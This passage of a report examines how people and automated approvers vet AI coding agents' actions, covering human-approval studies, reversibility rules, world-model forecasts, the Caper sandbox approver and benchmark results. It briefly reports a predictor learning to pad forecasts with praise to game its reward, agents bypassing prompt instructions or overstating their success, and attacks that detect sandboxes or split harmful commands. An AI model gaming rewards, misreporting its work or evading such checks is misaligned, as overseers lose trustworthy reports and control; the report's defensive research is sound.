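| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column exaggerates the difference somewhat. People who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt, so the people who were prompted may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the whole result. Of all 245 overreach actions in the rules group, including those the rules blocked, 60 percent ran, compared with 40 percent when people approved each action.

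Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved more. Having set rules may have made them feel the assistant was already under control, though participants in all three groups reported high control. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group. Among the 94 usable participants from the earlier, fully randomized recruitment, the gap was larger, 25 points.

Some overreach is welcome, and many people were probably happy for the assistant to call the airport. But some approvals contradicted what the same person had said shortly before. In 56 cases, a rule-writer was asked to approve a kind of overreach they had said the assistant should never commit, and they approved it in 24.

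The experiment shows that a clear description of an action's immediate effect doesn't guarantee a refusal. The prompts stated the effect correctly and in plain words, for example that the assistant would permanently delete a timesheet, and many people still approved. But the experiment didn't test whether a good forecast would have changed their answers, because participants saw no simulated outcomes, such as an employer asking for that timesheet a month later, and no alternative plans. They also wrote their rules for cases they hadn't seen, while someone reviewing a plan has a particular case in front of them. The money and data were imaginary too, and professional developers could behave differently.

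The result counts more directly against having the agent ask in every doubtful case, because a rule that tells it to ask doesn't reduce the number of decisions a person has to make.

### A rule for sorting decisions

Several published rules are meant to separate the choices an agent can make alone from those it should refer to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask a person when its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. Ghanem uses five criteria: the severity of an error, reversibility, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, also lists reversibility and the scope of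 an agent's actions among its risk factors.

For coding plans, the approver can use a shorter rule based on reversibility, reach and the predictor's uncertainty. They apply it to each predicted effect, since one command can have several.

An effect is reversible if someone has tested a way to undo it completely, in time to prevent lasting harm. Deleting a file that the next build will recreate counts as reversible, but an untested backup isn't enough to make a deletion reversible. An effect has reach if it touches other people or live systems. The predictor's uncertainty is low if someone has checked the effect by looking up the relevant settings or running the plan on a realistic copy of the system. A model's stated confidence isn't enough, because the reliability of such forecasts is a separate question.

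| Effect | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, stays in the agent's workspace | Agent decides | Agent decides |
| Reversible, reaches other people or live systems | Agent decides and reports it | Person decides |
| Irreversible | Person decides | Agent checks first, then person decides |

No experiment has tested this rule, but a case study in IMDA's framework describes a company, Dayos, that has used a similar one for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. An agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval, and the agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent. The case study reports lower licensing costs but doesn't give error rates. Much also depends on how a request is categorized.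 The agent can handle "access requests" without an engineer but is barred from "permission modifications", although granting someone access can require changing a permission.

It helps to write the rule down instead of relying on the agent's sense of when to ask. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models short scenarios in which they could act, ask or refuse. All ten asked less often when they had to do the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5 percent of the time when judging but only 4.2 percent when doing the task. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Making an action irreversible made every model less willing to act, but whether other people would see the result had almost no effect, so an agent left to its own judgment may neglect an action's reach.

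Three of the models were also tested with an explicit written policy, and they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 percent of the time. But those tests supplied the relevant facts, and an agent that can apply the rule perfectly will still misclassify an effect if it doesn't know the effect is irreversible. IMDA also advises enforcing approvals through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

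The choices left to an agent can change as evidence accumulates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements when agents have demonstrated reliability. Under Ghanem's framework, a person always makes that change, so an agent can't expand its own authority.

### Three coding tasks

Suppose an agent has to rename a function in sixty files on its own branch (a separate line of changes in version control). One command restores the old files, and nobody else uses the branch, so the agent decides everything, including what to do when a test fails, even if the predictor can't identify which tests will break. By contrast, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, asks by default before it edits files in a new session. It decides when to ask by the type of tool, so it takes up the user's attention with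 a change that is easy to undo. If the function belongs to a library that other people download, publishing the new version affects them too and needs its own decision.

A fix to an online shop's checkout page is harder to classify. The agent can restore the previous version within a minute, but the shop may never recover orders lost while the page was broken. The agent can write and test the fix alone, while a person decides how many customers receive it. The person might approve a release to 1 percent of customers, with an automatic return to the old version if failed payments increase. Ghanem's framework similarly lets an agent deploy a patch within preset limits if tests and automatic rollback exist, and otherwise requires approval.

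The account deletion shows where the rule can fail. The plan saves a copy of the accounts table, so the deletion looks reversible. The agent might even test the copy by restoring it, find every account in place and conclude that it can go ahead without asking. But the invoices would still be gone. The rule covers only the effects that someone has listed, so it misses any that the predictor missed.

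A stricter check would catch this one. The agent could delete and restore the accounts in a copy of the whole database, then compare every table with its original state. This would reveal the missing invoices and move the deletion to the bottom row of the table. The company could then choose whether to save the invoices first or archive the accounts instead. Copying a large database might take hours, but that is still less work than reconstructing two years of invoices.

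## Producing the predicted consequences

A forecast can come from a model that predicts what a plan would do, or from a trial run that records what the plan does to a copy of the environment. Prediction is quick and works for almost any action, even sending an email. A trial run needs the copy, but it can reveal effects that neither the agent nor its supervisor thought of, such as the loss of the invoices.

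### Asking a language model to imagine the result

The simplest predictor is a general-purpose language model that reads a proposed action and describes what would happen. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using a language model to emulate tool calls and find an agent's risky actions. The real tool never runs, so the test does no damage. But the model only predicts the tool's effect, and the code behind the call may do something else.

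The model also needs the right information. In the simplest setup in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the predictor receives a description of the environment, the session history and the next action. That input would include the CASCADE rule only if the description mentioned it or the agent had already looked it up. Wu and colleagues gave a predictor more information. It reads the command and the working folder, then follows references from file to file up to three levels deep, within a limit of 16 files and 32 KB. It can't read compiled programs.

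Designers also have to choose what the model predicts. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting the whole next state from predicting only the change. Whole-state prediction suits small environments, and in structured text games it has reached about 99 percent accuracy for single steps. On a web page, which can contain thousands of words and symbols, a click typically alters only a handful, so researchers often have the model describe only the change. The change is also what an approver wants to read. However, one study in the survey found that such descriptions worked about as well as full pages over short horizons but lost accuracy fastest over longer ones.

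A forecast can be accurate in most respects and still mislead. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which a world model's total error had little to do with how well an agent planned, but errors in details relevant to the decision mattered a great deal. A forecast of the account deletion could correctly predict the number of accounts, the running time and the output, but still be useless because it left out the invoices.

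A language model can also write a program that works out the consequences. For the deletion, that program could read the database's rules and count the rows each rule would affect. It would give the same answer every time, and an engineer could check it. But it would cover only the mechanisms written into it, so if the database also had a trigger, a routine that runs automatically after a deletion, the program might miss whatever the trigger removed.

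### Training a predictor on recorded interactions

A world model can instead learn from records of how real environments responded. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two such models, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 10 million sequences of actions and responses. The sequences come from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects, websites and Android phones. Each model receives the earlier actions and responses, the next action and usually a description of the starting state. It then writes what the environment would return, such as an error message or the next page.

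Training has three stages. The model first learns from the recorded sequences and from texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. It then learns from about 7,000 selected examples to reason about the next state before writing it down. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for each prediction, based mostly on another model's score and partly on automatic checks.

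During that last stage, the model learned to raise its score by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". An approver who read this in a forecast would take it to mean that nothing would go wrong. The team countered the problem with the automatic checks and by giving no credit for praise where an exact match was required.

The team tested the models on 2,170 steps for which it had the real response. The larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, compared with 58.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the model it was built from. Each score is an average of five ratings, including format and realism, so it is not the percentage of predictions that were correct. Factual accuracy had the lowest rating.

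The scoring also requires an exact match only for output that follows from the session. The contents of files that existed beforehand just have to look plausible, since no simulator could guess them. This leniency matters to an approver, because a predictor asked to display an existing Makefile (a file of build instructions) could invent one and still score well. The team found that simulations became less faithful without a sufficiently detailed starting state, so anyone using such a model for approvals would have to supply the relevant files and settings.

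Even a perfect prediction of the response can leave out the harm. PostgreSQL's response gives only the number of accounts deleted, so an exact prediction of it would not include the invoices. The approver would have to suspect that the number of invoices might change, then ask for a second prediction, such as the result of counting them afterwards.

The Qwen team uses its model mainly to train other agents. In one test, practice in simulated environments raised an agent's benchmark score from 65.4 to 69.7. This gain is weak evidence that the model's forecasts are accurate. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* cites two studies in which agents kept much of the benefit even when researchers replaced the world models' training targets with mismatched or meaningless ones.

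*ANTE* (2026) trains a coding agent to forecast what its commands will do and checks the forecasts by running the commands. If the agent predicts that a command will finish cleanly and it crashes, the forecast counts as a miss. The check works only for consequences that the run reveals. In one of the paper's examples of an agent working without forecasts, a change to the web framework Django passed every target test but broke authentication for some sites. The agent couldn't get the authentication tests to start, so a forecast that authentication would still work would have gone unchecked.

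### Forecasting the end of a plan

Many world models predict one step at a time. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), for example, predicts the next screen of a desktop program, first as text and then as an image. Someone approving a 40-step plan needs to know how it ends, and chaining one-step predictions to find out is risky because each one builds on the last. If, for illustration, each prediction had a 95 percent chance of being right, independent of the others, the first 10 would all be right about 60 percent of the time, and all 40 only about 13 percent.

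One alternative is to forecast the finished product, such as the completed web page or the customer list after the clean-up. People who don't program can judge that more easily than a series of screens. But it shows only what the user asked for. In the account-deletion example, the finished customer list would look right, with the active customers still there and the inactive ones gone. The approver would also need a list of everything else that would change.

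*Foresee* (2026) shows people images and short videos of what lies ahead in a task. At two fixed points in each task, they see the available methods with their consequences and must choose a method before continuing. The system previews a later step by combining that step's planned action with the current screen. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, so if one of them renames a folder, the preview could still show the old name.

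The simulator in *DynaDrive-Bench* is a program that calculates the intermediate steps. The software around the driving agent requires a new simulation before the first action, after every interruption or new instruction, and before the agent gives up. A similar requirement seems sensible elsewhere, because *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* cites research in which agents that could call an accurate simulator rarely used it well.

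### Running the command first

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each shell command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. Their opening example is the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and builds the program again. The project's Makefile determines what gets deleted. In one project the command removes only the `build` folder, while in another it removes the source code and the project's history, so an approver who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

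Caper handles each command in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network switched off. A tracing tool records the processes that start, the files they use and the connections they attempt. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses this record into a short effects report, which lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
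4. A language model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way.

Caper keeps the result it has just examined, so an allowed command runs only once and no setting can change between the forecast and the real run.

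The report has to be short to be usable. The median raw record is 62.5 KB, mostly routine system activity, and the median report is 0.9 KB. In one case, an agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, apparently to check which other software the project needed. The script also read a credentials file and tried to connect to outside addresses. Caper reduced 165 KB of records to a 3.4 KB report, and the approver blocked the command because such a check needs neither action. The report also includes the number of events omitted, so the approver knows how much it covers.

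In another case, a user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deletes three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and its approver blocked the command because data had apparently disappeared and there was no backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

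Caper's success here was partly luck, because the hidden commands included `VACUUM`, which compacts a database file. In SQLite, which the example appears to use, a file normally keeps its size when someone deletes a table, so without `VACUUM` the report might have shown only that the file had changed. To catch the loss of its invoices this way, a company would have to add each table's row count to the report.

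### What the experiment found

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first set has 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, which pairs ordinary development requests with specific harms, such as leaking a password or deleting data. In some tasks the agent comes across planted instructions, in others it could easily make a mistake, and in the rest the user asks for something that the project's files show to be dangerous.

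The second set, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The harmful code may be in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command but a tool that does only its job. Blocking the twin's command counts as a false block.

| System | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
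|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (mainly fixed rules) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (safety model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (safety model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (safety model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS (changes shown afterwards) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
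| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Stricter review wouldn't have fixed the other approvers' main weakness. TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 87 percent of the YoloFS-Ext tasks, but it stopped the harmful command in only 9 percent of the dangerous tasks. It blocked exactly as many of the harmless twins, as expected of an approver that can't distinguish them.

The researchers ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a third company, as the agent, so the auto mode figures don't describe the product as people normally use it. The comparison with Caper inside Claude Code is still informative, because both used the same agent and reviewing model. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut harm from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on YoloFS-Ext, where the harm is always hidden, and from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on SABER.

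Caper did no better than auto mode at preventing data destruction, the kind of harm the invoices represent. In SABER's data-destruction tasks, harm remained in 14.3 percent of tasks with Caper and 13.0 percent with auto mode, a difference of about one task. Inside Claude Code, Caper's figure was 18.2 percent. These samples are small, but they give no reason to think Caper protects databases better than auto mode.

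But the agent safely completed fewer of the SABER tasks with Caper, 48.6 percent compared with 57.4 percent without approval, mainly because it declined or paused more often. Caper added only about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one, on top of the roughly three seconds the model took to decide. The test projects were small, however, and copying a large database would take far longer.

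The researchers tested their own system, ran each task once, and corrected what they considered errors in SABER's scoring. With the original scoring, Caper left harm in 9.0 percent of tasks, compared with 16.0 percent for the best of the six other systems, so the corrections don't explain its lead.

YoloFS also lets the agent see what a command did, but only after it has run. The agent can then undo the changes, and a person reviews the remaining ones before they reach the real files. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. An agent may not be the best judge of whether to reverse a command it has just run.

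This comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because the researchers rebuilt its interface and scored the files before a person could review them. A reviewer might have caught some of the 36 harmful results, but the review would have come too late to protect a password the agent had already sent out.

### Predicted and observed effects compared

Wu and colleagues also gave the same approver different evidence about the YoloFS-Ext tasks. In one version, it received only the conversation, including the command. In another, it also received the effects predicted by the file-reading model described earlier, and in a third, it received the effects observed in Caper's sandbox.

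| Evidence for the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction looks slightly safer, with 4 harmful outcomes against 8, but chance could easily produce that difference. The gap in false blocks is larger, at 63 twins against 1.

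According to the researchers, a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, and an uncertain approver tends to block. This is clearest for compiled programs, which the predictor can't read. When the approver saw predicted effects, none of the dangerous compiled programs caused harm, but it also blocked all 24 of their harmless twins, so it wasn't identifying which programs were dangerous.

Only 24 of the 63 false blocks involved unreadable programs. The other 39 involved scripts and Makefiles that the predictor could have read. With observed effects, the approver blocked one compiled program among the twins and none of the scripts or Makefiles. Apparently, the approver is less likely to allow a script based on a model's prediction that it will do no damage than based on a record of the run.

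False blocks matter more in ordinary work, where most tools are harmless. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the tools an agent runs would do hidden damage (an invented rate). At the experiment's rates, 10,000 runs with predicted effects would produce about 6,100 false blocks and 4 cases of harm, while the same runs with observed effects would produce about 100 false blocks and 8 cases of harm. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the blocks based on predictions would involve a dangerous tool, compared with nearly half of those based on observations. A person who received these blocks as warnings would soon have good reason to ignore the ones based on predictions.

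Caper's false-block rate may be slightly understated, because it counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks. At most 102 of those tasks were dangerous, so at least 5 harmless twins had a command blocked, although only 1 counted as a false block.

Harm also depends on what the report contains. Removing the changed lines from it raised harm from 7.8 to 13.7 percent. Without them, the approver could still see that a file had disappeared, but when a tool had replaced a file's contents, it saw only a change in size.

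Good evidence didn't make up for a weak approver. With a less capable model as the approver, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. The approver in every version was a model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a person would interpret the same report well.

### Which plans a sandbox can rehearse

Caper reviews one command at a time, but the same method could cover a plan. The agent would carry out the whole plan in the sandbox, and the approver would see the combined changes before any reached the real environment. If the plan only changes files, the company can keep the files from the trial. It usually can't replace a live database with the sandbox copy, because customers will have placed new orders in the meantime. The agent then has to repeat the changes on the live database, where the result may differ.

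Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects that leave the sandbox, so Caper switches the network off and records attempted connections. Wu and colleagues suggest that other systems could send the traffic to a recording proxy, a program that logs each request and returns a placeholder reply. The approver could then read an email exactly as the agent would have sent it, but could only guess how the recipient would respond. If later steps depend on the reply, the rest of the trial would be based on the placeholder.

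| Part of the plan | What a trial run can show | What someone still has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files in a project | The files that changed, and how | How the program will behave in real use |
| Changing a database | The rows that changed in a copy | Effects of anything that changes before the real run |
| Sending an email | The recipients, text and attachments | What the recipients will do |
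| Making a payment | The payee and the amount | Whether the payment goes through, and whether the payee will refund a mistake |
| Updating a live service | How a test copy behaves | How real customers and their traffic will affect it |

A trial also covers only one run. A script that deletes old files on the first of the month would look harmless on any other day. Wu and colleagues add that an attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful inside it, or could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper in these ways. Caper also handles only shell commands, so it doesn't review a direct edit that overwrites a settings file.

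Most long plans will mix observed and predicted effects, and the approver needs to know which are which. Under a useful rule from a prompt in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), a simulated result may count as feasible, rejected or unknown, but never as verified, which requires a real screen that shows the effect. In a forecast for the account deletion, the loss of the invoices could be labelled "observed on a copy made this morning", but the claim that no former customer will complain could only be labelled a prediction.

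## Testing whether a model foresees harm

A predictor can be right about nearly every plan and still miss the harmful ones, because most plans are harmless. Suppose a company tests a predictor on 1,000 plans, 10 of them harmful. The predictor labels each plan risky or safe, and the company then runs the plans on a copy of its systems to check the labels. The predictor labels 80 percent of the harmful plans risky, but also 10 percent of the harmless ones.

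| | Flagged as risky | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless plans | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here (8 + 891) ÷ 1,000, or 89.9 percent. A program that always answered "safe" would score 99 percent, because it would be right about the 990 harmless plans, but it would miss all 10 harmful ones. A company that chose between the two by accuracy would pick this useless program, even though its risk recall is zero and the other predictor's is 80 percent.

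Precision is the share of flagged plans that are harmful. Here it is 8 of 107, or 7.5 percent, so a reviewer would read about 13 flagged plans for each harmful one. If the predictor flagged only 1 percent of the harmless plans, it would flag about 18 plans in all, and nearly half of them would be harmful. Precision also depends on how common harm is. If half the plans in the test set were harmful, the original predictor's precision would be 89 percent, so precision measured on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in ordinary work.

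Even with 7.5 percent precision, the predictor could be useful. At six minutes a plan, reviewing the 107 flagged plans would take about 11 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000. About 0.2 percent of the other 893 plans would be harmful, down from 1 percent of the full set. Whether the company can accept two harmful plans going unreviewed depends on how much damage they would do, which could be anything from destroying a draft to destroying two years of invoices.

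A warning can also count as correct when it concerns the wrong danger. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) checks for this with a measure called risk consistency. Among cases where either the predictor or the reference label indicates a risk, it measures how often both name at least one of the same broken rules. Suppose a forecast of the account deletion warned only that the agent would see customers' names. The warning would count toward recall because the plan is harmful, but an approver who hid the names and then approved the plan would still lose the invoices.

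All these measures require someone to find out what a plan really does. *Software World Models* (2026) trained a model to predict which parts of a software system a change would affect, and used a program to score the predictions against the results of running the change. If the labels came only from harm that people had noticed, the account deletion could easily be labeled harmless.

### Risk as a probability

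Some predictors give a probability instead of a label. They are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the plans they rate at 20 percent risk turn out to be harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) defines by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence. For each group b, it takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and it weights the gap by the group's share of all N predictions:

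ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

A predictor can have a low error without being useful. One that assigned a 1 percent risk to each of the 1,000 plans would have an error of zero, but it couldn't distinguish the harmful plans from the rest.

Calibration can also look good on average but be poor where it matters. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) points out that the measure averages over all cases, while the dangerous errors are those among the cases a system lets through. If the predictor had put the risk of each of the 893 cleared plans at 0.1 percent, it would have been off by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the real risk would have been more than twice its estimate.

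*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a risk score for a whole plan before any tool runs. Recalibrating the score cut its calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013, on a small set of synthetic plans. However, the score depends on what the plan declares, through features such as its length, its cost and the number of steps marked irreversible, so it would not reveal that deleting accounts also deletes invoices. The full system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 on the synthetic plans but 0.59 on an outside benchmark where harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools.

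A company that wants to adjust how much risk triggers a warning needs scores that are spread across a range. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a content-moderation model that reasons before it decides and puts 99.8 percent of its scores at almost exactly zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1 percent, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that confidence was also unreliable in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the best classifiers it tested.

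Agents tend to overestimate their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing terminal tasks before starting, and every model was too confident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. The largest gap in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) came from a Gemini model that, after attempting its tasks, estimated its success rate at 77 percent when it was actually 22 percent. Asking the models to look for bugs in the work reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it. These estimates concern success, not harm, but they are a reason to distrust an agent's assurance that its own plan is safe.

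Overconfident estimates can still help a reviewer decide which plans to read first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but needed recalibration before it could serve as a probability. However, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that scores pooled across tasks mix foresight with task difficulty. An agent that is confident on easy tasks and doubtful on hard ones can score well without being able to predict which hard tasks it will fail.

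### Looking further ahead

If a predictor is right about each step 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a 30-step plan right only about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰). Many of the errors, such as a wrong file date, wouldn't matter to an approver. If only one in ten concerned a lasting effect, the forecast would get all the lasting effects right about 94 percent of the time.

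Errors are rarely independent, though, since each prediction builds on the last. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes three cases. If the system shrinks small errors at each step, the total error stays bounded. If it passes them on at the same size, the total grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If it magnifies them, the upper limit on the total grows geometrically. In a coding plan, a wrong prediction about a file's contents stops mattering once the agent overwrites the file, but one about which folder the agent is in can make the predicted result of every later command wrong.

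Prediction accuracy also depends on the environment. In *From Word to World* (2025), a trained predictor stayed 91 to 96 percent consistent with the real environment over many steps in three structured text environments. Its predictions drifted in more open-ended ones. Giving the predictor real observations along the way reduced the error substantially.

Shorter forecasts avoid much of this error but can end before the harm appears. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database migration that causes damage one or two steps after the action.

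### Do forecasts make agents safer?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether predictions improve what agents do, using four acting models and two simulated environments. HarnessAudit covers digital office work with limits on tools and data, such as publishing a report without private details. IS-Bench covers household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan safely.

Each agent was tested under three conditions. In the first, it had no outside forecasts. In the second, it could consult a predictor but did not have to follow its forecasts. In the third, a guard checked each proposed action, blocked those whose predicted risk was too high, and returned them to the agent for revision. The same model normally served as both agent and predictor.

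The table gives the results for the office tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent breaks limits on tools, resources or information. The completion score gives credit for partly finished work.

| Acting model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
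| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced forecasts raised the safety scores of all four models by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. Completion fell for three of them, most for GLM-5.3-Flash. The smallest safety gain may be due to chance, since Qwen3.5-27B's safety score varied by 2 points across three runs without forecasts, which served as a baseline for different predictors.

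Optional forecasts didn't reliably help. They lowered Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by 3.4 to 5.9 points, depending on which of three predictors it used. The agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 percent of office tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate at which this turned an unsafe action into a safe one never exceeded 20 percent. One agent received a risk score of zero for a compliance report and filed it unchanged, and the evaluation recorded a broken access rule.

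In the household tasks, enforced forecasts clearly helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash, raising the share of tasks it completed with confirmed safety from 20.4 to 33.0 percent. That share fell from 28.3 to 21.2 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and by less than 2 percentage points for the other two models. These figures are noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor in these tasks, yet its share was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available than when it wasn't.

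Averaged over the acting models, office tasks took 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) with enforced forecasts as without them, and household tasks took 3.2 times as many. *DreamGuard* (2026) likewise lists the resources each check requires as a weakness of guards that use language models to look ahead.

### Recall falls at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors, five in each environment, on records of finished tasks. Each predictor received the record up to a proposed action and judged whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The later action was up to five actions ahead in the office tasks and up to two ahead in the household tasks.

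The predictors often had fairly high accuracy while missing many of the risky actions. Several had much lower recall for later actions than for the proposed one, though their accuracy barely changed. But Qwen-AgentWorld, the predictor trained on recorded interactions, kept comparatively stable recall in the office tasks when it judged the later action directly.

The method of prediction also mattered. For the most distant office actions, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate when it first predicted the intermediate steps than when it judged the risk directly, but its recall was lower, meaning that it caught a smaller share of the risky actions. A program that always answers "safe" is the extreme case, because it can be accurate when most actions are safe but catches none of the risky ones.

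Forecasting harm from a written plan may be easier than the decline suggests, because the predictors had to guess what the agent would do next as well as whether it would be dangerous, whereas a plan lists the later actions. But agents change their plans when something fails, so an approver can't assume the agent will follow the list. Giving predictors the full safety rules for the task could improve recall, which is a good reason to include the company's own rules in the predictor's input.

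### When the explanation is irrelevant

To find out why the guard helped, Zhao and colleagues altered its feedback. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, and removed the risk score and the suggested alternatives. In another, they reversed the predictor's judgment, so that the guard blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. The results for Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks were:

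| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety gain grew when irrelevant text replaced the explanation, so the agent didn't need a meaningful explanation to break fewer rules. Being stopped was apparently enough. This doesn't show that the prediction was worthless, because the guard still used the predictor's original judgment to allow or block each action. The explanation also seems to have helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish, since completion fell by 10.5 points without it.

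The reversed prediction shows that a guardrail can improve safety merely by obstructing the agent, without foreseeing harm. Most proposed actions are probably harmless, so a guard that reverses the judgment blocks most of the work, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. With the prediction reversed, Gemini-3.7-Flash had a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. A guard that blocked the same share of actions at random would help separate the effect of obstruction from that of foresight, but the study didn't include one.

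The pattern also varied between models. When given irrelevant text, GLM-5.3-Flash behaved like Qwen3.5-27B, but Gemini-3.7-Flash became less safe and less likely to finish, so the content of the feedback evidently mattered for Gemini.

Gemini also gained most when the researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox and used the result as feedback. Its safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and completion rose slightly. The safety scores of the other two models tested this way did not improve. In Caper's tests, by comparison, the main advantage of observed effects over predicted ones was fewer false blocks, as Wu and colleagues found.

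A guard that checks one action at a time can block a dangerous action and then allow it later. In one household task, the agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guard let the agent pour with the strip still on, and the task failed its safety check.

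### Agents that don't use an accurate forecast

Better predictions won't help an agent that ignores or misreads them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of the environment in which to try actions. The simulated results were accurate, so any failure to benefit came from how the agents used them. The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on four kinds of task, including grid puzzles and robot manipulation.

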